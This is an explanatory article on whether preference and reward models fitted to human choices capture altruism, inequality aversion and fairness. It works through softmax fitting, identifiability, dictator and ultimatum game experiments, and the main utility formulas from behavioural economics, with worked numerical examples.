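# Do preference models learned from human choices capture altruism and fairness?

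## What is a preference model, and what are altruism and fairness in it?

A preference model is a function that scores options by how much people prefer them. Researchers fit the function to choices or judgements people have already made, then use it to predict later choices or to guide an AI system. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes economists who fitted one to Danish car ownership and used it to predict the effects of a lower tax on new cars. AI companies fit preference models to people's judgements of chatbot answers, then train the chatbots to produce answers that score well.

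Many of the choices used to fit these models affect people other than the chooser, such as tipping, donating, splitting bills and turning down offers they find insulting. Social preferences, as economists call them, are preferences that depend on what other people receive or do as well as on one's own payoff. Which social preferences a fitted model captures, if any, depends a good deal on how the fitting works, which is simple enough to do once by hand.

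### Fitting a model to choices

The modeller starts with a set of options and a utility function, a formula that turns each option into a number. The formula contains weights that the modeller doesn't know yet. For a choice that affects two people, one of the simplest formulas is the chooser's own money plus *w* times the other person's money. If *w* is zero, the chooser doesn't care what the other person gets. If *w* is one half, the chooser values a dollar for the other person as much as fifty cents for themselves.

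Real people don't choose the same thing every time, so the modeller also needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always. For two options A and B with utilities U(A) and U(B), it reads:

P(A) = exp(U(A)/T) / [exp(U(A)/T) + exp(U(B)/T)]

T is the temperature, a measure of how noisy the choices are. Suppose someone can either keep two dollars or hand both to a stranger, and her *w* is one half. Keeping the money has a utility of 2 and handing it over has a utility of 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so she keeps the money with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 she keeps it 88 percent of the time, and at a very high temperature about half the time.

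With only two options, the softmax rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for paired comparisons, in which only the gap between the utilities matters. Utilities of 102 and 101 give the first option the same 73 percent probability as utilities of 2 and 1, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

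To fit the model, the modeller starts with the observed choices and looks for the weights that make them most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If a person keeps the two dollars in 73 of 100 trials, and the temperature is 1, the best estimate of *w* is one half.

But the modeller usually doesn't know the temperature either. Take a person with a *w* of zero and a temperature of 2. Her utilities are 2 and 0, the gap divided by the temperature is again 1, and she too keeps the money 73 percent of the time. An egoist whose choices are noisy therefore produces the same data as a half-altruist whose choices are less noisy, and more trials of the same choice wouldn't separate them. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) raises this worry about real experiments: noise in people's decisions can change how altruistic their choices look even when their preferences stay the same,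 so studies that sort people into preference types may misclassify some of them.

A choice between keeping two dollars and giving the stranger four can help tell the two people apart. The half-altruist now values both options at 2 and chooses each half the time, while the egoist still keeps the money 73 percent of the time. Economists use the term identifiability for the general issue of whether data, however plentiful, can single out one set of motives among those that fit.

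Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain it, a person always picks her best option, but the observer sees only part of her reasons. The softmax formula follows if the hidden part has a particular bell-like distribution. AI researchers more often treat the noise as imperfect rationality. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that human errors are systematic, since people respond to how a choice is framed and misjudge small probabilities. The dispute matters for generosity because an unexpected gift could be a mistake or could come from a motive that the modeller left out of the formula.

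The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences depend only on score differences and are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that people violate both assumptions in practice. The model is still used because it is convenient and, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a useful approximation that often works well.

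### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

The choice between keeping two dollars and handing them over is a simplified dictator game. In the usual version, an experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum of money, say ten dollars. The dictator decides how much to pass to a second person, who can only accept. Most dictators give something, even though they don't have to.

The ultimatum game starts with the same division, but the receiver can refuse it, and then both get nothing. A receiver who turns down two dollars out of ten gives up two dollars to deprive the other player of eight, which someone who cared only about money wouldn't do.

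In the ultimatum game, the receiver can refuse the offer, so even a selfish proposer has a good reason to offer a decent share. Experimenters prefer the dictator game for studying generosity because the receiver can't refuse. But a dictator may still have a selfish reason to give some money, such as not wanting to look greedy to the experimenter or to herself.

### Altruism, inequality aversion and fairness

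Altruism here means putting a positive weight on another person's payoff or welfare, whether that person is better or worse off than oneself. An altruist is therefore glad when a richer neighbour gets richer. The *w* in the formula above measures this weight.

Inequality aversion is a dislike of gaps between payoffs. Economists call a gap disadvantageous inequality when the person has less than others and advantageous inequality when she has more. Someone who dislikes both will give to a person who has less, and will resent a gain for a person who has more or even pay to prevent it.

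Fairness is the broadest of these ideas because it covers any view about who ought to get what. Inequality aversion is one such view. Others are that people should receive according to their work or their need, and either can require a very unequal division.

An office example shows how these ideas differ. A manager asks Priya to nominate one colleague, or nobody, for a bonus worth 5 percent of that colleague's salary. Priya and Lena each earn 40,000 dollars, and Tom earns 60,000. Lena did most of the work on the last project. Whatever Priya decides, she gets nothing.

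If Priya values other people getting money, she names Tom, because his bonus would be 3,000 dollars and Lena's only 2,000. If she dislikes gaps between her own pay and her colleagues', she names nobody, because any bonus would leave her further behind someone. If she thinks rewards should follow work, she names Lena. But 2,000 dollars may do more for Lena's welfare than 3,000 would for Tom's, so an altruist who counts welfare rather than money could also name Lena.

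In most situations, several motives favour the same choice. When the dictator in a dictator game has ten dollars and the stranger has none, altruism, discomfort at being ahead and a belief in equal shares all favour giving some away. A single gift is therefore poor evidence about which of these motives the giver has.

### Where preference models come from

Three kinds of preference model are relevant to altruism and fairness. The first comes from behavioural economists, who fit utility functions with a few named weights to choices in games like the two above. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) describes two examples from 2002: Andreoni and Miller estimated an altruistic utility function from a range of dictator games, and Charness and Rabin proposed a general formula with two parameters, whose values determine whether it describes competitive people, people averse to inequality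 or people who want the largest total payoff.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards an agent pursues from the sequence of actions it takes. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, partly to build machines that behave well in tasks whose goal nobody can write down. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

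A reward model is a preference model that engineers train on comparisons of AI outputs and then use to train a language model. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers then take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single score, and adjust the whole model until the marked answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

The adjustment uses the same arithmetic as the two-dollar example. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person marked. If the scores are 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person preferred the first answer and 1.31 when she preferred the second. The scores move further in the second case. No parameter in such a model is labeled "altruism", and if the model captures altruism at all, it is spread over a very large number of parameters. Engineers usually pool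 many people's verdicts into one score, so the fitting also determines how much each side counts when people disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a hidden social-choice assumption.

### Three things "capture" can mean

Two people can disagree about whether a model captures altruism and both be right, because the word covers at least three achievements.

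By the easiest standard, prediction, a model captures altruism if it forecasts how often people will give, and how much, in choices it was not fitted to. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) tests this in a fairly demanding way. It takes preference parameters estimated for each of 96 people from one set of games and uses them to predict behaviour in dictator and ultimatum games.

Recovering the motive is much harder. In an example from Rawat and Rust, a model defines the reward of each action as the logarithm of how often people take it. This model fits the observed behaviour perfectly by construction, but its rewards generally don't match what people want. Without further assumptions, many different rewards fit any given behaviour equally well.

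Even in a model with only a few weights, it is hard to infer motives from choices in the dictator game. Under the simple formula, a person who values a stranger's dollar less than her own should keep all ten dollars, and a person who values it more should give them all away. It doesn't predict splits such as seven and three, which real people do choose. To fit them, the modeller has to add another assumption, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs or a diminishing value for each further dollar. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes that the motive inferred from giving depends on which assumption the modeller adds, and that inferring altruism from giving alone is unreliable.

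Some people doubt that there is a clear motive to recover from choices. Lambert mentions behavioural economists who treat a preference less as a fact about what someone values than as an indirect measure of habits of mind, perceived norms, a sense of duty and the fear of breaking the law. He also mentions a minority who think preferences are too hard to measure, because people have preferences about one another's preferences. This second concern is especially serious for altruism, where one person's utility already depends on another's.

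The last sense of "capture" is acting on the motive in a new situation. A wrong account of what someone wants can go unnoticed until circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a robotics experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018), who trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to copy a demonstrator and then disabled two of its legs. The copying method failed completely, but a method designed to separate the demonstrator's goal from the circumstances of the demonstration let the ant find a new, crawling gait.

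*Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* describes experiments by Dana, Cain and Dawes and by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which some people who gave money in a dictator game would have preferred to avoid the game altogether. A model that attributed their gifts to concern for the receiver would predict the gifts correctly, but it would mispredict what these people do when they can opt out of the game.

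How closely a preference model needs to capture the motives behind people's choices depends on its use. A charity that wants to forecast next year's donations can use a model that only predicts well, at least while conditions stay stable. An AI system that divides a budget among people in circumstances its designers never collected data on needs a model that captures those motives more closely.

### What people say and what they choose

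The data are either stated or revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says she wants or would do, such as how much of ten dollars she would give to a stranger. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her actual choices, such as how much she gives to the stranger when handed ten real dollars.

Reward models learn mostly from stated preferences, since they are trained on direct comparisons between options, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class as stated. A person who marks the more generous of two chatbot answers as better loses nothing, whereas a player in the dictator game who gives away three dollars ends up with three dollars less.

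A costly choice doesn't always show the chooser's real preference. Lambert, drawing on work in development economics, distinguishes what a person wants from what she judges to be better, and choices are mainly evidence of what she wants. A player in the dictator game can keep all ten dollars and sincerely believe that an even split would have been better. A model fitted to her choice will put a different weight on the stranger than a model fitted to her judgement, even though neither dataset contains an error.

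## How much do people give in dictator games, and what changes the amount?

Giving in the dictator game costs the giver real money, and the recipient can't refuse the split, so gifts are fairly clean evidence of the giver's preferences. Economists mostly agree on how much people give under standard conditions, but they disagree about why, because changes that don't affect the payoffs can eliminate most of the giving.

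### The standard result

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran an early dictator game in 1986. Students could split 20 dollars evenly with another student or keep 18 and leave 2, and three quarters chose the even split. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) puts the chance that a student would receive the money at about 5 percent, so the students had little to lose by sharing.

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) used real money and allowed a wider range of splits. They seated dictators in one room and receivers in another, and told them that five or ten dollars had been "provisionally allocated" to each pair. In the ten-dollar game, 79 percent of dictators gave something and 20 percent gave half. The most common gift was three dollars. Doubling the sum from five dollars to ten did not significantly change the share people gave.

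The same researchers also ran the ultimatum game and found that proposers offered significantly more than dictators gave. Someone who only wanted to be fair would offer the same in both games, so fairness alone can't explain ultimatum offers.

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), the largest summary of the early evidence, pooled more than a hundred experiments published over 25 years. On average, dictators gave about 28 percent of the money. In about 36 percent of some 20,000 individual decisions, the dictator gave nothing; in 17 percent, exactly half; and in 5 percent, everything. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) puts the usual average lower, at roughly 20 percent. Engel's average is probably higher because he included games with needy recipients or charities, and people tend to give more to them.

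Neither average describes a typical dictator well, because so many people give nothing or exactly half. Engel fitted two kinds of statistical model to the data. A hurdle model treats whether to give and how much to give as separate decisions. A Tobit model treats zero as a limit set by the rules, so that some of the people who gave nothing would have taken money from the receiver if they could. List and Bardsley had already run experiments in which dictators could take money.

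### Anonymity from the experimenter

In an ordinary dictator game, the experimenter knows who the dictator is, but the receiver doesn't. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) suspected that the experimenter's knowledge affected how much dictators gave. Participants might worry about looking greedy, or might think that their choice would affect whether the laboratory invited them back.

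So they devised a procedure that kept anyone from finding out what a particular dictator had done. Fourteen dictators each received a plain envelope. Twelve envelopes each held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only slips. Each dictator opened her envelope inside a cardboard box at the back of the room, kept ten pieces in any mix of bills and slips, and left ten for the receiver, so all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. A receiver who found only paper couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept all the money or had never had any.

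Two thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and 84 percent gave a dollar or less. Two gave half, and one gave nine dollars.

This is far below the 79 percent who gave something in the ten-dollar game of Forsythe and colleagues, but anonymity wasn't the only change. The instructions were also different, some envelopes contained no money, and a fellow participant supervised. Hoffman and colleagues later removed the supervisor and the envelopes without money, and giving stayed about as low, which rules out both as explanations but not the instructions. Bolton and colleagues directly tested whether being observed by the experimenter affects giving. They found no evidence that it does, and concluded that differences in written instructions better explained why results varied between studies.

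Another of Hoffman and colleagues' treatments partly supports this conclusion. They described the division as a sale in which a "seller" named a price that the "buyer" had to pay, and they gave the role of seller to people who did well in a quiz on current events. The experimenter could see every choice, yet giving fell so far that the researchers could not clearly distinguish it from giving under full anonymity. Anonymity may well reduce giving, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of telling people that the money is theirs.

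### Earned money

Most dictators divide money that an experimenter has just given them. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had some dictators earn the money by answering test questions. Fewer than one in five dictators kept everything when the money was unearned, compared with 70 percent or more when they had earned it. When dictators who had earned the money were also anonymous to the experimenter, 95 percent kept everything. Buchanan (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, gives a figure of 97 percent for the version with higher stakes. Cherry and colleagues note that in an earlier anonymous game with unearned money, people still shared in about 40 percent of cases.

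A dictator who keeps money she earned may be selfish, or she may think it fair that rewards follow work. Oxoby and Spraggon (2008) had the receiver earn the money instead. Dictators gave more, and some gave away more than half, whereas selfish dictators would have kept the money no matter who had earned it.

So earning the money changes who seems entitled to it. A formula that uses only the two final payoffs can't capture this, even if it penalizes the gap between them.

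### The option to take

List gave both players five dollars and gave the dictator another five to divide. In the standard version, dictators could give from nothing to five dollars. In a second version they could also take one dollar from the receiver, and in a third they could take up to five. In a fourth version, dictators had the same choices as in the third, but both players first earned their money by sorting and handling mail for a charity's fundraising campaign.

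| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The second row is the hardest to explain with ordinary models of altruism. Suppose a dictator in the standard game gives one dollar, which leaves her with nine and the receiver with six. If her preferences depend only on the final payoffs, she prefers nine and six to ten and five, which she could have had by giving nothing. Letting her take a dollar adds the option of eleven and four. She might switch to that, but she has no reason to switch to ten and five.

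Yet some people apparently did. The share of dictators who gave something fell by 36 percentage points, while only about a fifth took the dollar. Even if every one of those takers would otherwise have given, the others must have moved from giving something to giving nothing. (These were different people in different sessions, and the standard version had only 24 dictators, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.)

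When the money was earned, two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took. Only 13 of the 47 took anything, significantly fewer than when the money was a windfall. Dictators both gave less and took less with earned money, which looks more like respect for property than simply greater selfishness.

Bardsley (2008), whose experiment came before List's, let dictators give up to seven units of money or take up to two. He also found that people gave less when they could take. Engel's meta-analysis had found that the option to take had no statistically significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, reran his analysis and found most of it robust, but they traced this result to how he had coded the option. In their version, the option to take significantly reduces giving.

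This differs from a "taking game", in which the receiver starts with the money and the dictator decides how much of it to take. The possible final payoffs in a taking game are the same as in the ordinary game. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) combined 39 experiments covering 7,262 offers and found that dictators were more generous when the receiver started with the money, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This difference is small, but a utility function that contains only final payoffs predicts no difference.

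### Staying ignorant and paying to leave

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between option A, which paid the dictator six dollars and the receiver one, and option B, which paid each of them five. Choosing B gives the dictator one dollar less and the receiver four dollars more, so under the formula from the two-dollar example, a dictator should choose B if her weight on the receiver's money, *w*, is above one quarter. In this plain version, 74 percent chose B.

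In another version, the dictator still got six dollars from A and five from B, but she didn't know what the receiver would get. The receiver's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button.

An altruist should click. If she doesn't, she expects the receiver to get three dollars from either option, so she takes A, and her expected utility is 6 + 3*w*. If she clicks, she can always choose the option that pays the receiver five dollars. Half the time this costs her a dollar, so her expected utility is 5.5 + 5*w*. Clicking is better whenever *w* is above one quarter, which is also the condition for choosing B in the plain version. About three quarters of dictators in that version met the condition.

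But 44 percent didn't click. Among the dictators whose hidden payoffs were the original ones, only 38 percent chose B, about half the share in the plain version. Both groups in that comparison were small, with fewer than 20 people each. Still, many people seem willing to be generous when they know how their choice affects someone else, but also willing to avoid finding out.

The paid-exit experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) is even harder to explain by concern for the receiver. Dictators first decided how to split $10. The experimenters then offered each dictator $9 to leave, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never learn about the game. In the first study, 11 of 40 dictators took the offer.

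Leaving with nine dollars is worse for the dictator than keeping all ten and no better for the receiver, so no value of *w* can make it the best choice. A dictator who wants the receiver to have money could give some away. Aversion to inequality does little to explain the choice either. Someone who disliked being ahead so strongly that she'd pay a dollar to reduce the gap from ten to nine would do better by splitting the money evenly.

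In a second study, the researchers compared the usual game with a private one, in which the receiver would never learn where any money had come from. Nine of 21 dictators paid to leave the usual game, compared with only one of 24 in the private game. Most of those who left seem to have wanted to avoid the receiver knowing that they had given little.

### Why people give

Altruism can explain some of these results. A third of dictators gave something in the cardboard-box experiment, where they had no audience, and people who could take all of a receiver's windfall often left some of it. At least half of the dictators in List's third version took less than the full five dollars. But if altruism is a fixed weight on another person's payoff, it can't explain why people choose so differently when the payoffs are the same.

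A common alternative explanation is that people follow norms, meaning shared rules about what one ought to do in a given situation. Because one can invent a norm after the fact to explain any behaviour, Krupka and Weber (2013) measured the norm separately. They described a dictator game to people who weren't playing it and asked how socially appropriate each possible action would be. They paid these raters for matching the most common answer in the room, which gave them a reason to report what others would think rather than their own opinions.

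Krupka and Weber then modelled a dictator's utility as the value of her money plus a weight, γ, times the appropriateness of the action. Two actions with the same payoffs can have different ratings. For example, raters were harsher on a dictator who ended up with all the money by taking the receiver's half than on one who started with everything and kept it. Dictators shared more in the version with the harsher ratings. They found that money and the measured norms together predicted changes in behaviour across several versions of the game, including some from earlier studies, and that the weight on norms was fairly stable across experiments.

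List interprets his results in a similar way. When dictators can only give or not give, giving nothing is the most selfish choice. When they can also take money from the other player, giving nothing becomes a moderate choice, and they can feel decent without giving anything. He calls this interpretation speculative because his experiment changed the choices but didn't measure what people thought of them.

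People may obey the norm because they agree with it or because they care what others think of them. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) tested the second possibility with a game in which the players could see each other. The dictator divided 20 dollars, but a chance mechanism sometimes overrode her choice and gave the receiver a fixed low amount, either nothing or one dollar. The receiver learned the outcome but not whether the dictator had chosen it.

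When an override was more likely, more dictators chose the low amount themselves and fewer chose an even split. If they cared only about the payoffs, the chance of being overridden shouldn't have affected what they chose for the cases in which their choice counted. When the fixed amount was one dollar rather than nothing, their choices tended to cluster at one dollar. It's hard to think of a view of altruism or fairness under which one dollar out of 20 is the right amount to give, but a dictator who gives it can blame bad luck.

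People can also care about their self-image. Even with nobody watching, the dictators who didn't click the button could tell themselves that they didn't know they were hurting anyone. Being observed also doesn't always make people more generous. In Dufwenberg and Muren (2006), dictators who were paid in front of everyone gave less on average than those paid in private.

The most sceptical view is that dictator giving is an artefact of the laboratory, and that it shows how people respond to experimenters but very little about how they treat strangers. Bardsley raised this possibility in the title of his article, and Hoffman and colleagues had already described how it might work. A participant in a strange situation tries to work out what the experimenter wants. When an authority figure gives her money and asks how much she'd like to pass on, the question suggests fairly strongly that she should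 give some. Even random assignment of roles might seem to participants like an attempt to be fair, which they feel they should imitate.

These explanations overlap more than people debating them sometimes suggest. People who want to look good are usually trying to meet a norm, and a norm against greed may exist because people care about one another. The experiments are better at showing that a fixed concern for payoffs can't fully explain giving than at showing how much of a particular three-dollar gift each alternative explains.

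### The case that social preferences are real

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) reviews three decades of research and concludes that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference, while purely self-interested people are a minority. It discusses the experiments on people's concern for their image at length, and it draws on much more evidence than the dictator game.

Receivers in ultimatum games turn down money to punish low offers. In experiments modelled on employment, "workers" respond to higher wages with more effort, though they'd earn more by doing the minimum. Bystanders pay to punish a dictator who treated someone else badly. Researchers have repeated such experiments dozens of times with anonymous players who interact only once. Fehr and Charness report that many of the behaviours persist at stakes of up to 10,000 dollars. An explanation based on awkwardness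 in front of an experimenter would have to account for all of these behaviours, including those that look spiteful.

They also argue that selfish-looking behaviour doesn't always come from selfish preferences. If several receivers compete for a share of the same sum in an ultimatum game, they accept very unequal offers that leave the proposer with most of the money. A receiver who hates unequal offers may still accept, because if she refuses, another receiver will probably take the offer and the proposer will keep just as much. She can have the same preferences as in the two-player game but no longer be able to act on them.

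This is a good reply to the claim that selfish behaviour in one setting refutes social preferences in general. It's less effective against List's result, where dictators could give just as much as before, or against the finding that some people paid to leave. Fehr and Charness themselves call the standard games a poor tool for identifying the precise properties of social preferences. They also warn that anonymous experiments with strangers may remove important parts of social life. If so, the low gifts under strict anonymity could understate how much people ordinarily care about others.

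List's conclusion is fairly close to theirs. He thinks his data show that social preferences matter, since people kept avoiding the most selfish choice available, but that these preferences don't take the form the best-known models give them. The dispute is largely about whether people carry a stable concern for others' payoffs from one situation to the next, or whether the situation helps determine what they care about. The evidence from dictator games alone fits the second view better. Both views are compatible with most people not being perfectly selfish.

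### What a model fitted only to payoffs would learn

Fitting the model will produce a weight on the other person's money whether or not people gave because they cared about that person. In the two-dollar example, suppose a woman's true *w* is zero, so she doesn't care what the stranger gets, but refusing to give makes her feel greedy, which is as bad for her as losing a dollar. Keeping the two dollars then has a utility of 1, and giving them away has a utility of 0. At a temperature of 1, she keeps the money 73 percent of the time.

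A modeller whose formula contains only payoffs will estimate her *w* at one half, the same as for a true half-altruist, and the estimate will fit the data just as well. If she then chooses in a setting where keeping the money doesn't feel greedy, perhaps because she earned it or because nobody can see her, the gap in utility rises to 2 and she keeps the money 88 percent of the time. The fitted model still predicts 73 percent.

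Mixing data from the two settings doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of choices from each, the best single estimate of *w* is about 0.29, and the model predicts that she keeps the money about 81 percent of the time. That prediction fits the average well but is wrong in both settings.

Some choices would affect the estimate of noise instead. No value of *w* makes paying a dollar to leave the game the better option, so a model with only payoffs and a softmax rule has to treat every such exit as a mistake, even though it may have been deliberate. The more people leave, the higher the temperature the modeller will estimate, and the more random their other choices will appear.

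A modeller can add the missing inputs: who will see the choice, who earned the money, what else the person could have done, and how appropriate other people consider each action. Krupka and Weber's formula is a simple example. The modeller may also need to consider what counts as one choice, since Bolton and colleagues found that dictators who played several games decided how much to give based on the money available in the whole session rather than in each game.

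Extra inputs help a model only if they vary in the data. Varying the payoffs, for example by changing the price of giving, can separate some motives from others, but it won't reveal the effect of an audience if every choice in the dataset had the same audience. A model given only the payoffs will predict the same gift whether the two dollars are at stake in a collection plate passed along a church pew, at an anonymous online checkout or in a laboratory with an experimenter watching.

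## Can choices separate altruism from dislike of inequality?

Suppose only the payoffs in a dictator game vary, while the audience, the source of the money and everything else stay the same. A person may give because she wants the other person to have more or because she dislikes the gap between their payoffs. Economists have expressed both motives as formulas, which often predict different choices but make largely the same predictions for the game that experimenters have used most.

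### The main formulas

Let *x* be the chooser's own payoff and *y* the other person's. The simplest formula for altruism is the one from the two-dollar example:

U = x + wy

Fehr and Schmidt's formula of 1999 has no fixed weight *w* on the other person's payoff. It takes the chooser's own payoff and subtracts a penalty for any gap:

U = x − α(y − x) when she is behind

U = x − β(x − y) when she is ahead

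Alpha (α) measures how much she dislikes being behind, and beta (β) how much she dislikes being ahead. If alpha is 0.8 and beta is 0.6, having eight dollars when the other person has two is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 to her. Having two dollars when the other person has eight is worth 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8.

Multiplying out the brackets gives (1 − β)x + βy when she is ahead and (1 + α)x − αy when she is behind. So someone who dislikes inequality puts positive weight on a poorer person's payoff and negative weight on a richer person's.

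Charness and Rabin (2002) wrote a formula for people who care about the total payoff and about whoever has the least:

U = (1 − λ)x + λ[δ × min(x, y) + (1 − δ)(x + y)]

Lambda (λ) is how much the chooser cares about anything besides her own money. Delta (δ) is how much of that concern goes to the smaller payoff rather than to the total. If both are one half, the formula becomes x + 0.25y when she is behind and 0.75x + 0.5y when she is ahead. She then values a stranger's dollar at 25 cents of her own money if the stranger is richer, and at about 67 cents if the stranger is poorer. She cares less about the stranger's payoff when she is behind, but the weight she gives it never turns negative.

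Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

U = [(1 − a)x^ρ + ay^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight on the other person's payoff, and rho (ρ) sets the trade-off between equality and the total payoff. If rho is 1 and the weights are equal, only the total matters. As rho falls, unequal outcomes become less attractive, and at very large negative values only the smaller payoff matters. Two people can give a stranger the same weight and still disagree about whether to accept more inequality for a larger total.

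### Why dividing a fixed sum can't separate the motives

In the standard dictator game with ten dollars, *y* is always 10 − *x*. When the dictator keeps at least half, Fehr and Schmidt's formula simplifies to (1 − 2β)*x* + 10β, and the simple altruism formula becomes (1 − *w*)*x* + 10*w*. If *w* is 2β, the two formulas differ only by a constant, so they predict the same choices.

A person with a beta of 0.2 and no altruism behaves exactly like an altruist with a *w* of 0.4, at every split from ten and zero to five and five. Their softmax probabilities are also the same, so more trials wouldn't distinguish them. They match because each dollar given raises the recipient's payoff by one dollar and shrinks the gap by two. *Inferring Hidden Motives* makes the same criticism of fixed-sum games. The two formulas can make different predictions for gifts of more than half, but few people give that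 much.

The two motives can also lead to the same choice when the altruist's utility formula is curved. Suppose an altruist has ten dollars to split and her utility is √x + √y, which ranks outcomes in the same way as Andreoni and Miller's formula with equal weights and a rho of one half. An even split gives her a utility of 4.47 and keeping seven dollars gives her 4.38, so she gives away five. An inequality-averse chooser with an alpha of 0.8 and a beta of 0.6 gets a utility of 5 from an even split and 4.6 from keeping seven, so she also gives away five.

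### Options that change the total

Now suppose both choosers must pick between five dollars for each person and six dollars for themselves with ten for the other person. The altruist values the equal outcome at 4.47 and the unequal one at 5.61, so she takes the unequal one. The inequality-averse chooser values the equal outcome at 5 and the unequal one at 6 − 0.8 × 4, or 2.8, so she takes the equal one, giving up a dollar to stop the other person from getting five more.

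At a temperature of 1, the altruist takes the unequal outcome about 76 percent of the time, and the inequality-averse chooser takes the equal one about 90 percent of the time. The inequality-averse chooser is therefore nearly four times as likely as the altruist to choose five dollars each, and about fifty times as likely to do so three times in a row.

But choosing six dollars for oneself and ten for the other person doesn't show that someone is an altruist, since a selfish person would also rather have six dollars than five. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to offer a choice in which helping the other person means taking less money.

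Fehr and Charness describe tasks of both kinds that Charness and Rabin gave to about 220 students. In one task, the chooser received 400 units whatever she did, and decided whether the other person would receive 400 or 750. Sixty-nine percent chose 750. Anyone with a positive alpha should have preferred 400, so most of these students seem not to have minded falling behind. The result is weaker evidence about altruism, because helping cost the chooser nothing.

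In another task, the chooser could take 375 instead of 400 to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750, and half of the students did so. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this choice can only be a mistake, because the chooser gives up money to end up behind. The simple altruism formula predicts it for any *w* above 25/350, or about seven cents on the dollar. But the cost was small, so selfish people whose choices were noisy might also have accepted it fairly often.

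In Engelmann and Strobel (2004), about 380 economics and business students chose between allocations for three people. The chooser's payoff was the same in every allocation, so self-interest could not affect the choice. The students had to trade off raising the total payoff, raising the lowest payoff and reducing inequality. Fehr and Charness report that the total and the lowest payoff both mattered a good deal, while reducing inequality had no significant role.

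This design separates the motives well, but the answer may have depended on which students took part. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) found that most economics and business students preferred a larger total to more equality, while most students of other subjects and most low-level employees of banks and financial institutions preferred more equality to a larger total.

### Changing the price of giving

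Another approach keeps the division task but changes what a gift is worth. Suppose the chooser has ten tokens. Each token she keeps pays her one dollar, and each token she passes pays the other person an amount that the experimenter varies. If a passed token pays four dollars, the price of giving is 25 cents per dollar received. The table shows how many tokens four people would pass.

| Chooser | Passed token pays $0.50 | Passed token pays $1 | Passed token pays $4 |
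|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist with utility √x + √y | 3.3 | 5 | 8 |
| Inequality-averse, α = 0.8 and β = 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Cares only about the total | 0 | any number | 10 |
| Cares only about the smaller payoff | 6.7 | 5 | 2 |

When giving is cheap, the inequality-averse chooser, who cares only about the smaller payoff, stops at two tokens because both people then have eight dollars. The altruist passes eight tokens, keeping two dollars and giving the other person 32. When giving is expensive, the altruist passes fewer tokens, but the inequality-averse chooser passes more because it takes more tokens to equalize the payoffs. Rho measures this difference. If rho is below zero, a person spends a larger share of her budget on the other person as the price of giving rises.

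Andreoni and Miller gave 176 students 8 to 11 such choices each, at different prices. They first asked whether concern for others can take the form of a well-behaved preference ordering, or whether people who give are being irrational. To find out, they tested whether the students' choices were consistent, using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

For example, a woman would fail the test if she made the following two choices. She first has ten tokens, each worth a dollar to whoever gets it. She keeps three dollars and gives another person seven, though she could have kept seven and given two with a dollar to spare. Later she has eight tokens, each worth one dollar to her or two dollars to the other person. She now keeps seven dollars and gives two, though she could have kept three and given seven with one and a half tokens to spare. No stable ranking of the outcomes leads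 to both choices, as long as she has some use for the leftover tokens.

Andreoni and Miller report that over 98 percent of the students made consistent choices. This is good evidence that people's giving responds to prices in an orderly way, at least within one session. Consistency doesn't point to any particular motive, though, because all four people in the table would pass the test, and so would someone who always kept everything.

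Andreoni and Miller compared each student's choices with three rules: maximize your own money, the total, or the smaller payoff. Forty-three percent of students followed one of these rules exactly, and the researchers assigned the rest to the closest rule. These labels are fairly loose, since students who came closest to selfishness without matching it exactly still put an average weight of 0.24 on the other person. Giving also never cost less than 25 cents per dollar, so even a student who always kept everything could have had a *w* of up to one quarter.

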